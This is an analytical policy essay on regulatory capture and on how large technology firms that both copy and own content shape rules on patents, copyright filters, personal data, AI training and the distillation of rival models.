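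Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how a company can gain control of a rule without winning over any official. American agencies must consider everything people submit about a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how much they may send. A company with plenty of lawyers and engineers can submit comments, memos and petitions until smaller groups lack the resources to keep reading them. Wagner called this information capture. She thought it was most likely with technical issues, such as pollution rules, and could happen even when the dominant participants weren't trying to manipulate anyone. Rules about crawlers and training data are technical enough to be at risk.

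### What an accusation of capture has to prove

Stigler thought that one could work backwards from a rule's results to its purpose. He wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They ask for three things instead:

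1. A view of the public interest that other people could show to be mistaken. It might rest on what majorities repeatedly vote for or on a calculation of economic welfare. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

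A firm's approval of a rule is evidence only about the firm's intent. The firm may like the rule for the same reasons as everyone else, or it may accept a rule it dislikes because it fears a worse one. Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal limits on cotton dust in factories. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and he inferred that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the limits may also have survived because American laws are hard to change or because the public supported them.

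Even a firm's private letters may not prove that a rule has been captured. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that Olney expected capture.

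They also distinguish weak capture, where the rule still leaves the public better off than no rule would, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule or with a wholly new one. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Dickinson's argument for legislating less therefore needs some reason to think that Google's influence would cancel out an AI law's benefits, beyond evidence that Google would influence the law.

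Industry can also capture a rule by weakening it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think this has become more common than the barriers to entry that worried Stigler. A dual-role firm may want weaker copyright in what it copies and stronger barriers around what it owns, so someone who looked only for barriers to entry would miss the weakening of copyright.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases. Because it requires intent, it excludes the accidental version of Wagner's information capture. When officials come to share an industry's outlook, such as the belief that AI progress depends on free access to data, Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if companies had set out to spread the belief for their own benefit and it harmed the public. Lobbying also happens mostly in private, so a true accusation may fail for lack of documents.

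A strict standard for capture is less of a problem if one keeps capture separate from entrenchment, because whether a rule is entrenching depends on its effects, which can be shown without proving intent. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman has noted that even rules that improve safety on balance can favour large firms. The American requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective imposes costs that established companies can bear more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Such rules can harm small firms without any bad faith by large ones.

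Capture is also harder to identify in access rules because courts, standards bodies and companies make many of them. A company that writes its own terms of service hasn't captured a regulator, because none is involved. An accusation of capture makes sense only against the judges or legislators who give those terms legal force.

### Two studies of influence on AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups, mostly in the United States. The team did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in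 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in nine.

Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, and most worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that shut out newcomers. The interviews are good evidence of which channels well-informed people were watching in early 2024, when there was little AI regulation to capture, but they don't show that any channel changed a rule. The table may also have prompted some of the answers. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and no other goal in more than seven, so the experts would have had trouble agreeing on the public interest that capture is supposed to undermine.

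A second, larger study reached much more alarming conclusions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, drawn from earlier research and media reports. The team marked every passage that fitted one of these mechanisms in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common involved the framing of public debate and what they call elusion of law, which includes violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

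The 249 instances come from news reports. Reporters write about lobbying when a law is under negotiation, so the total is a poor measure of lobbying in quieter months or in places reporters seldom visit, such as standards bodies. Each instance is also a tactic, which the researchers could record whether or not it changed a rule. On a broad reading, a company that argues in court that training is fair use might count as eluding the law, but if the judge agrees because the company has the better argument, no capture has occurred. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their evidence is a good reason to look hard at these tactics, but it can't establish that the tactics worked on a particular rule.

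Neither team measured a causal effect, which would require comparing a rule that companies lobbied over with a similar one they didn't, or an early draft with the final text. Public comments on proposed rules, the subject of *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), are one source for such comparisons.

### A good rule that every firm supports

Suppose a legislature requires all crawlers to obey a single opt-out signal, a line in a site's robots.txt file, and makes developers that ignore it pay damages. Checking for the line costs a start-up almost nothing. The bill would be good policy even if Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all endorsed it.

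Anyone who accuses the companies of capture needs a view of the public interest. A reasonable one is that owners should easily be able to refuse the use of their material, and that new developers should still be able to get enough material to compete. A critic might object that this ignores people who use AI models and benefit when developers train on more material. But if the view is right, the accusation fails because the rule serves both aims. The companies still gain, since they have large sites to protect and copied much of the web before the rule existed.

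Something similar happened in 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcasting band. Scholars commonly blamed existing stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a reexamination of the historical record found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. But stations that didn't exist yet could not object, and neither can AI developers that nobody has founded. Counting endorsements would leave them out, so the view of the public interest has to include them from the start.

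Suppose that an early draft also required developers to remove opted-out pages from the datasets they had already collected, and that the final law doesn't. The law is still better than no law, but it falls short of the stated public interest and entrenches the established companies, which can go on using pages that a newcomer can't get. Whether it is captured depends on why the clause was dropped. If the companies lobbied against the clause and committee papers show that legislators dropped it for that reason, this is weak capture, and the remedy is to restore the clause and keep the law. If officials dropped it because they had no way to check old datasets, there was no capture, even though the companies benefited. The hardest case is when the companies lobbied and the officials had their own doubts about enforcement, because one must then judge whether the clause would have survived without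 the lobbying, and the public record often won't settle that.

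## What happened when firms with two roles shaped earlier rules?

Between 2015 and 2019, new rules changed how companies license Wi-Fi patents, police copyright on video sites and handle personal data. Large firms had interests on both sides of each rule. The rules are old enough to have had visible effects, but the evidence is much better for patents and personal data than for copyright.

### Patents in technical standards

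A technical standard such as Wi-Fi lets devices from different makers work together, and it can draw on patents from dozens of companies. The MPEG-2 video standard, for example, involves 425 patents with 28 owners (Schmalensee, *Standard-Setting, Innovation Specialists, and Competition Policy*, 2009).

Before a standard is set, a patent owner competes with the owners of alternative technologies. Once manufacturers have designed products around the standard, the owner can charge them extra because they can't easily switch. Economists call this hold-up. Motorola initially asked Microsoft for $6 to $8 for each Xbox console that used its Wi-Fi patents, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2015). A court decided that a reasonable royalty was about 3.5 cents.

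Standards bodies try to prevent hold-up by asking patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, often called RAND in American documents. An owner who makes the promise must at least negotiate non-exclusive licences in good faith. The promise doesn't fix a price, which is how Motorola's price and the court's could differ by a factor of about 200.

Many members of standards bodies both own patents and make products. According to a 2008 article in Competition Policy International, any firm that sells products wants other patent owners' royalties to be low, whether or not it holds patents itself. Firms that do both also tend to go easy on each other because, as Shapiro argued about chip makers, each could sue the other. Schmalensee contrasts them with innovation specialists, which license inventions but make no products. Since a specialist can't be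 sued over products, it has less reason for restraint.

Schmalensee's model complicates this picture, because a firm that wants to pay low royalties may still want to charge high ones. Suppose that two manufacturers sell identical devices, and that the keenest buyer would pay $100 more than a device costs to make. If each manufacturer owns one of two essential patents, his formulas have each charging the other about $45 a device. If two specialists own the patents instead, each charges about $33. The manufacturers ask for more because they gain twice, once from the royalty and again when the rival sells less. But each of them pays only one royalty, so its bill is $45, while a manufacturer that deals with two specialists pays $67. Consumers are better off in the first case even though each patent owner is greedier. (With a different demand curve the specialists ask for more per patent, but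 the total bill is still lower when the manufacturers own the patents.)

Rivals do much worse when one manufacturer holds the only essential patent and the products are identical. That manufacturer then sets a royalty so high that the others make nothing, which is the same foreclosure as in the example of the platform that withheld its 8 units.

Schmalensee also worried about letting manufacturers negotiate royalties together before choosing a standard, a remedy that American and European officials had begun to favour. If a specialist and an integrated firm offer equally good technologies and underbid each other, the integrated firm can let its royalty fall almost to zero because it still earns money from its products. The specialist can't if it has any fixed costs, so the committee may choose the integrated firm's technology even when that technology is slightly worse. If the companies can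 also make side payments to each other, the advantage can switch to the specialist. He concluded that competition policy should favour neither type of firm.

Patent pools, which license many owners' patents as a package, show what firms with both roles choose. Layne-Farrar and Lerner (2011), in *To join or not to join*, studied pools built around standards, because a standard makes it fairly clear which owners could have joined and didn't. They found that vertically integrated firms, which have both roles, were more likely to join. Among members, those with contributions of similar value were more willing to divide royalties by the number of patents each contributed.

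Integrated firms probably like pools because a pool gives them access to everyone's patents at a known price and returns some of their own payments. Joining a pool doesn't prove that a firm wants low royalties, though. Who owns the competing products also matters. In Gallini's (2015) model, pools are more efficient than separate pricing, but consumers do better when an outsider rather than a pool member owns the product that competes with the pool's.

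### The fight over Wi-Fi royalties

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes the Wi-Fi standards. When a draft standard may need someone's patent, the IEEE asks the owner for a letter of assurance. The owner can offer licences for free or on reasonable terms, promise not to sue, or refuse. The IEEE can't force anyone to reply, but it considers a missing letter when it decides whether to approve the draft.

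In 2007 the IEEE invited owners to state their maximum royalty in these letters. Only two of the next 40 or so did, so in 2013 a committee began to rewrite the policy. The new version took effect in March 2015. An owner who promised reasonable terms could no longer seek an injunction (a court order to stop selling a product) unless the manufacturer refused to take part in a court case over the terms or to obey the result, including the result of a first appeal. A reasonable royalty had to leave out any value the patent gained from being in the standard. The policy also recommended basing royalties on the smallest saleable part that used the invention, such as a chip, rather than the whole phone. Owners had to license makers of parts as well as makers of finished devices.

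Patent owners complained that companies wanting lower royalties had taken over the IEEE's process for writing its patent policy. The complaint was serious, because the Supreme Court had already held that members who pack a standards body to suppress competition may break antitrust law. In that case, makers and sellers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had filled a meeting with new members recruited only to vote against plastic conduit. The IEEE approved its policy by votes of 3–2 in the patent committee, 14–5 in the standards board and 9–3 in the board of governors. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that the drafts had drawn 680 comments and that opponents had spoken at several stages, and it decided in 2015 not to challenge the policy. This record shows that opponents could make their case, but it is weaker evidence on whether the people who wrote the drafts favored one side, which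 was the main complaint.

The 2015 policy was balanced in the sense used here, because a company that made the promise had to license on the same terms it received as a buyer. It also helped new device makers, who could license the patents they needed without the threat of an injunction. It probably hurt firms that relied on licence income. *Bias to Suppress Royalties for Standard Essential Patents* argues that the policy removed the top of the range of royalties that patent owners could negotiate, which reduced their income.

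Firms with two roles didn't all take the same side. Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment, joined the companies refusing the new terms in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) observed in a letter that sophisticated companies can be innovators in one negotiation and implementers in the next.

The two sides measured the results differently and got different answers. According to the 2020 letter, patent owners refused the promise in 77% of the Wi-Fi letters sent between January 2016 and June 2019, a figure from the patent consultancy Kidon IP. Because of these refusals, the American National Standards Institute declined to approve two Wi-Fi amendments in 2019. In a JD Supra article, a critic of the policy counted 75% of those who sent letters in 2021 as rejecting the 2015 terms. But most of these owners were still willing to license. In the first quarter, 14 of the 15 who sent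 ordinary letters offered their patents under the old policy.

Supporters looked at participation instead. Patent Progress (2021) says that contributions to IEEE standards had been falling before the change and rose after it. C-IP2's *Study Finds IEEE's 2015 Patent Policy Sowing Uncertainty and Slowing Innovation* (2018) reports that a study by Kirti Gupta and Georgios Effraimidis reached the opposite conclusion. Timothy Simcoe and Qing Zhang found little or no measurable fall in participation, either after the IEEE's change or after the World Wide Web Consortium moved to royalty-free licensing in 2003. Unified Patents supported their study and published the summary, *Comprehensive Empirical Study on Multiple SSO IPR Policy Revisions Shows No Effect*.

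The letters and the participation figures can both be right, because engineers may have kept attending meetings while their employers' lawyers refused the new promise. If so, the policy harmed Wi-Fi's development less than its critics feared, but it also protected manufacturers less than its supporters hoped.

The government then changed its position twice. In its 2020 letter, the department said that its 2015 letter had never been an endorsement and that hold-up had turned out not to be much of a problem. It was more concerned about "hold-out", where a manufacturer uses a patent without paying because the worst it risks is a court-ordered reasonable royalty. In April 2021, under a new administration, the department reclassified the 2020 letter as "advocacy" (Haas and Singh, 2023).

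The IEEE revised the policy from January 2023, and its governors approved the change without objection, according to IEEE (2022). Comparative Patent Remedies' *IEEE Amends Its Patent Policy, Effective January 1* (2022) describes the revision as a partial retreat that still stops owners from seeking injunctions against willing licensees. Licences that an owner won by threatening an injunction can again count as evidence of a reasonable price, according to IPWatchdog (2022). Critics writing for Competition Policy International (2023) thought the changes minor in substance but vague enough to invite abuse. So the group that lost three votes in 2014 got part of what it wanted eight years later, mostly by refusing to sign.

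### Would the same thing happen with training data?

Hold-up and hold-out both have close equivalents in AI. A developer can't easily remove one book from a finished model, so an author who can get an injunction may be able to charge for the cost of retraining as well as for the book. A developer who faces no injunction can copy first and pay only if a court later orders it to. A newspaper or photo agency with no model of its own resembles Schmalensee's innovation specialist. It has little to fear from a countersuit, and joint negotiations with developers could leave it underpaid.

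The timing is very different, though, because the IEEE gets its promises before it adopts a standard, when it can still pick another technology. Courts usually rule on training after the copying has happened, and they have no alternative dataset to choose and no promise to enforce. Patent owners also tend to want their inventions in a standard, because every manufacturer then becomes a customer, whereas many authors don't want their work in a model at any price. A law that gave developers a FRAND-style right to train would take away the power to refuse, which is what forced the IEEE to compromise. Standards for AI crawlers are a closer match, since engineers write them before most sites adopt them.

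### Copyright filters

YouTube uses a system called Content ID to find copyrighted material in its users' uploads. A record company or film studio supplies a copy of its work, which YouTube turns into a digital fingerprint and compares with every upload. When an upload matches, the copyright owner can block the video, leave it up and track its audience, or collect the advertising money. Google, which owns YouTube, therefore had two roles long before it trained large AI models. It depended on uploads that often contained other people's music and film, and it owned the site and the filter those people relied on for payment.

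In 2016 the European Commission proposed requiring sites that host large amounts of uploaded material to take measures such as "effective content recognition technologies". Record companies supported the proposal because they thought YouTube paid them too little. Google campaigned against it. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, warned in 2018 that making sites liable for uploads would force YouTube to block videos whose rights it could not fully trace, citing the hit song "Despacito" as an example. She wanted a rule that protected any platform that made a good effort to help copyright owners find their works, a standard YouTube already met with Content ID.

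The EU adopted the measure in 2019 as Article 17 of its copyright directive, which also contains the opt-out from text and data mining. A site is liable for infringing uploads unless it has made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified, and has acted quickly on complaints. Services less than three years old with a turnover under €10 million have lighter duties. The final text doesn't mention recognition technology, but the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2022 that a site with a large volume of uploads has to use automatic filters to comply.

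Opponents such as Julia Reda, then a member of the European Parliament, argued that the rule would help the company it was aimed at. Google said in 2018 that it had already spent more than $100 million on its Content ID filter, while a new video site would have to build a filter or rent one from a supplier such as Audible Magic. Developing a filter costs about the same for a thousand uploads as for a billion, so the cost per video is far higher for a small site.

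Google fought this rule, even though it looks like a clear case of raising rivals' costs. Google was probably worried about the new costs of liability and licences, not the filter. YouTube would bear a lot of those costs because it had more uploads than anyone. Record companies would also gain bargaining power. And since most people watch YouTube for free, Google couldn't respond to its rivals' higher costs by charging viewers more. It would gain only if rivals left or advertisers paid more. Google's opposition is decent evidence that it didn't seek the rule, but the rule could still entrench it.

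It is hard to tell whether it has done so. Most member states missed the June 2021 deadline for putting the directive into national law, and TikTok was growing quickly anyway. YouTube's own figures cover only its filter, not the market. In the first half of 2021, Content ID made more than 722 million claims, over 99% of them automatically. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims and won about 60% of those disputes. The low dispute rate could mean that the filter is accurate or that most uploaders don't bother to complain.

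A duty on AI developers to filter out opted-out works, or to stop models from reproducing songs, would raise the same question of cost and be harder to meet. A fingerprint can catch a copy of a recording, but a model can produce something close to a song without matching any file. The exemption for young, small services is worth copying, though a start-up training a large model might pass €10 million in turnover while still far behind Google.

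### Personal data and the firms that websites kept

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It limits how websites pass visitors' data to outside vendors of services such as advertising, audience statistics and fonts. Google's advertising and analytics services collect data through other companies' websites, so the law threatened one of its sources of data. But Google also holds a great deal of data on its own users, and websites that cut back on vendors might drop the small ones first.

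Large American technology companies lobbied to soften the General Data Protection Regulation while the EU was drafting it. By March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Facebook had much the same two roles, was calling for other countries to adopt similar rules. He may have come to see the law's merits, or noticed that Facebook could comply with it more easily than other companies could.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 sites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned each homepage 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a visitor in France, and recorded which vendors' servers the browser contacted. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

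Concentration here is the sum of the squares of each vendor's percentage share of all links between sites and vendors, on a scale from 0 to 10,000. It rose 17% in that first week, from 146 to 171. The table shows the change for the whole market and its four largest categories.

| Vendors | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
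| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google's share of the links rose from 28.8% to 31.9% in the first week, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, concentration would have fallen by about 6%. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google's three main services each disappeared from about 5% to 6% of all the sites in the sample, but its share still rose because its rivals lost more.

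Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by almost the same amount on sites with and without a consent tool. Consent pop-ups, which could favour vendors whose names people recognise, therefore don't seem to explain the rise. The sites themselves were choosing which vendors to keep, perhaps because they thought a big vendor worked better or was less likely to get them into legal trouble.

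The law's effect is clearest in the first week. Three quarters of the fall in vendor use came within days of the deadline, and it's hard to think of anything else that would have caused it. But Johnson and colleagues had no group of unaffected websites to compare with, and only one scan from before the deadline. The later figures mix the law's effect with ordinary growth in the use of vendors. They also come from a period when regulators had fined nobody in this industry, so some sites may have decided it was safe to return to their old habits. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last.

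A second study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it. Websites aimed at people outside the EU also began using fewer vendors, although the law didn't bind them.

A copyright rule could have a similar effect on AI if it made businesses liable for the models they use. A bank would then have good reason to choose a large developer that could afford lawyers and promise to cover any damages, even if a smaller developer had been just as careful with its data.

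The recovery by the end of 2018 is less reassuring for AI. Websites could add their old vendors back with a few lines of code, but a start-up that arrives after free copying has ended can't go back and collect what its older rivals did.

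## What do these firms say about copying other people's works, and about copying theirs?

A late start-up faces this problem only if free copying ends. In the United States, a handful of lawsuits will largely decide whether it does. Google, Meta and Microsoft are defendants in several of these suits. All three argue that training is fair use, while restricting what others may collect from their own services.

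### Judging what a model produces

Google made its case most fully in its June 2026 policy paper. It compares a model that trains on public web pages to an art student who walks through a gallery for inspiration. Google argues that training doesn't pass a work's expression on to the public, so the legal test should be only whether a particular image or passage copies an existing work, however someone made it. Under its proposal, developers would use filters to stop models from reproducing works they trained on, and owners would report any copies that got through. Google doesn't want filters used to judge whether something is "too similar" to an earlier work, because it considers that subjective.

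Google had already proposed output filters in *A practical approach to creative content and AI training*. *AI, Copyright and the Public Good* (Williamson, 2025), a paper written for Google, also argued that copyright should focus on outputs.

In court, the argument depends on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the copying. A publisher copies a novel for people to read, while a developer copies it to find statistical patterns in how people write and uses them to build something else. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* draws on the history of AI training, including university research, for evidence that the purpose is to create new technology.

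This is a good argument for a model that learns from a novel and never reproduces it, since nobody who wants the novel can get it from the model instead. But if only outputs matter, developers have little reason to say what they trained on, and beSpacific notes that Google's position clashes with California and Colorado laws on disclosing inputs. Without disclosure, an owner often has to guess whether a developer used her work, and Google has used that uncertainty against its opponents in court.

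### Google's licence from its own uploaders

In March 2026 a group of independent musicians sued Google over Lyria 3, a model that turns a text prompt or an image into a 30-second song. They allege that Google exploited its control of YouTube to train the model on 280,000 hours of music and at least 44 million clips, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kogon v Google LLC*.

On 8 June, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, on grounds that don't include fair use. The musicians say Google should have paid for a licence, but Google (2026) argues first that they had already given it one. The licence that uploaders give YouTube and its affiliates, which include Google, covers the right to "reproduce, distribute, [and] prepare derivative works" from the upload, and a copyright owner can't sue a licensee for doing what the licence allows. Google doesn't concede that it trained on the musicians' recordings,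 which it calls an unsupported hypothesis.

The musicians answer that platform licences never expressly permitted generative AI training, according to Musosoup's *Google Tries to Dismiss Indie Artists' Lyria 3 AI Training Lawsuit*. The wording favours Google, because even the 2008 version covered the business of YouTube's affiliates, which goes well beyond hosting videos. But one of the main rulings that Google cites, a New York decision from 2022, is older than Lyria, and a judge may doubt that a band uploading a song in 2012 agreed to help build a song generator. No ruling on Google's motion to dismiss had been reported by early December 2026.

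The motion also shows how hard it could be for owners to police outputs. Google objects that the musicians haven't identified a single Lyria song that copies theirs. In answering a separate claim about imitated voices, it points out that Lyria sends each song only to the user who asked for it. It also argues that under *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court decision of March 2026, a service is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended that infringement. So a musician might have to discover a song that only one stranger has heard, and might then have a good claim only against the stranger. Owners can run their own prompts to look for copies, as the New York Times did before it sued OpenAI, but that is easier for a newspaper with lawyers than for these musicians, one of whom is a firefighter who writes songs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright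 Target* (2026).

If Google's licence argument succeeds, Google could train on YouTube even if the courts rejected fair use altogether. Its rivals have no such licence. In the example of the platform and the start-up, the platform owned its 8 units of material, but Google would get much the same advantage for free from material that belongs to other people.

The licence also allows YouTube to sublicense, so on Google's reading YouTube could perhaps sell training rights in a song without asking the musician. Instead, in December 2024 YouTube added a setting that lets creators allow outside companies, such as Meta or Amazon, to train on their videos, and left it off by default. The setting doesn't cover Google, so creators can keep Google from training on their videos only by not uploading them.

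Google published its defence of fair use 17 days after filing the motion, even though it might gain an advantage over its rivals if fair use failed. They would have to pay for material, while Google would still have YouTube. But Google probably needs the rest of the web more than an advantage in music and video. The two documents fit the split rule, under which a firm copies other people's material freely and controls what sits on its own service.

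Google faces a second, older lawsuit in California over AI training. In September 2025 the judge dismissed the claims about ten of Google's AI models but not those about Gemini, its main model, and let some infringement claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

### Meta's and Microsoft's cases

A group of authors sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* for training its Llama models on their books. Meta argued that training was transformative and that no single book had economic value as training data. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, but he thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful because of market dilution. This happens when a model floods the market with new books that compete with the originals without copying them. The authors had barely argued this point.

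Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of the AI cases, attributes Meta's victory to "poor lawyering" on the other side. As of July 2026, the fair use ruling had not gone to an early appeal, and a trial on other issues was scheduled. Publishers and authors have since brought a new suit against Meta. A judge dismissed a 3D artist's separate case, but Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that the artist may try again.

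Microsoft is OpenAI's co-defendant in the New York litigation that began with the New York Times's lawsuit. In a 2024 motion, Microsoft's lawyers compared the newspaper's fears to Hollywood's campaign against the video recorder. The studios lost that fight in court and later made a great deal of money from the technology. The comparison suits Microsoft, but a video recorder, unlike OpenAI's models, didn't need copies of films before it would work. Nearly 400 local newspapers also sued the two companies in June 2026, according to Copyhype (2026). By September the main cases were approaching summary judgment, when a judge can decide a claim without a trial.

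### What the same firms forbid

According to The Decoder, the music publishers' confederation, ICMP, found that Facebook, YouTube, X, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe have clauses requiring written consent for the use of data. The clauses differ, and the table gives the main restrictions from terms that six of these services published between 2023 and 2025.

| Terms | What they forbid |
|---|---|
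| YouTube | Automated access without written permission, except by public search engines that follow the site's instructions |
| Facebook | Automated collection without permission, even by visitors who haven't logged in |
| X | Crawling or scraping without written consent; training large models on posts from its developer interface |
| Google (general terms) | Automated access that ignores machine-readable instructions such as robots.txt; using its AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models |
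| Microsoft (consumer services) | Scraping data from its AI services; using that data to create, train or improve another AI service |
| OpenAI | Automated extraction of data or answers; using answers to develop competing models |

The two Google rows differ on scraping. Google's general terms require outsiders to respect robots.txt, which is about the same protection Google offers website owners, so anyone may crawl a Google page unless that file disallows it. YouTube's terms instead bar crawlers from collecting videos without YouTube's permission. Google thinks an opt-out is enough protection for a newspaper's articles, but it requires an opt-in for YouTube, its most valuable collection of other people's work.

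ICMP is therefore fair to say that Google asks for a double standard, but that doesn't mean either position is legally wrong.

### Does fair use oblige anyone to open a service?

The firms reply that copying and access are different questions. Fair use excuses copying a work, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a copy. A critic may reproduce part of a photograph in a review, for example, but has no right to enter the photographer's studio. A company that runs a website also pays for the servers and may have promised its users some privacy, so it can have good reasons unrelated to copyright for keeping crawlers out.

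By the same reasoning, newspapers can protect their articles by putting them behind a paywall or blocking Google's crawlers. Google accepts this and says it pays for access to some non-public content. Its gallery comparison is consistent with this, because a gallery can let students take inspiration from the paintings and still sell tickets and forbid cameras.

Recent rulings support the separation. In April 2026 a New York judge let Sony Music pursue a claim that the song generator Udio had bypassed YouTube's protections against "stream ripping", or saving a copy of something the site only plays. Udio had objected that those protections control copying rather than access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). In October a California judge refused to dismiss a similar claim by YouTube creators against ByteDance, the owner of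 TikTok, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Either defendant might show that its training was fair use and still lose over how it got the recordings.

So the firms' reply is sound as law. It works less well as a defence of the arrangement as a whole, for three reasons.

Google's position depends on a line between open and closed material, which Google draws differently in different places. Anyone with a browser can watch most YouTube videos without an account, so they seem to be the "publicly available" data that Google wants developers to be free to use. When the Lyria musicians accused Google of breaking technical locks on their recordings, Google answered that it had no need to, because the musicians had given it the recordings. That answer works only for Google. But Google also argued that the law protects a lock only if it controls every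 way of getting to the material. A company accused of ripping videos from YouTube could use that argument too, since YouTube lets anyone watch most of them.

Google also cited *X Corp. v. Bright Data* to defeat the musicians' claim about voice data. In that case, a court held that federal copyright law overrode X's state-law claims about scraping. The ruling also makes it harder for platforms whose users own the copyright, such as YouTube, to enforce contracts against scrapers. Lawyers often plead arguments in the alternative, and one motion doesn't commit Google to a policy. Still, Google has asked for a narrow reading of rules that it needs when it sues scrapers itself, as in its so far unsuccessful suit against SerpApi.

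Second, a newspaper and a video site don't get the same value from the right to refuse. YouTube can show a video to viewers while making it hard to download, but a newspaper that shows an article to readers also shows the text to crawlers, unless it can tell the two apart. A paywall drives readers away.

The third is the firms' own conduct. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon trained AI models on datasets that included YouTube videos, which other people had downloaded in breach of YouTube's terms. The firms may say that they never agreed to those terms and only used a file already in circulation, but a site like Facebook would be unlikely to accept that excuse from someone using a file of its users' posts.

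YouTube has done little to stop the mass downloading, The Decoder notes, citing The Atlantic. We'd expect this if dual-role firms protect each other from lawsuits, as chip makers do with patents. But YouTube may have other reasons. It doesn't own the copyright in most of the videos, and a lawsuit about scraping would invite questions about Google's own crawling.

### Training on a rival's answers

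A developer can also train on another model's answers, a method called distillation. The developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the replies and trains a cheaper model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller versions, and the dispute is about doing it with another developer's model.

OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower price. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House's science office issued a memo accusing organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to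 share information with the companies affected.

The developers give several reasons why distillation differs from their own training on other people's works. Their customers agreed to a contract, whereas most website visitors did not. The Chinese laboratories allegedly lied about who they were and got round a ban on access from China. A distilled model may also learn the original's abilities without its safeguards, such as its refusal to help with weapons.

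Fraud is a good reason to object, whatever the accounts were for. The contract argument is also reasonable, although many websites' terms now forbid AI training, and developers rarely treat those terms as binding. The safety argument would justify keeping some abilities away from some people, but the terms at OpenAI and Microsoft aren't limited to dangerous abilities. They would also stop an American start-up from using the answers to build a competing homework tutor.

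Developers, like authors, want to protect their investment. If training on novels is transformative because a model learns patterns from them instead of reprinting them, then training on ChatGPT's answers is transformative too. Distillation arguably does more harm, because the new model competes directly with the old one. Judge Chhabria had a very similar worry about books, and developers reject that argument when authors make it.

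Developers would struggle to bring a copyright claim over distillation. American copyright law requires a human author, so a model's answer may belong to nobody, and OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the answers they receive. Developers therefore rely on contracts and on the law against unauthorised access to computers. Contracts work fairly well here because a laboratory that wants millions of answers needs an account on the developer's programming interface, and must accept the terms to get one. A rule that allows copying but enforces contracts is ideal for a firm whose valuable material is behind a login, and much less useful to one whose material is on the open web.

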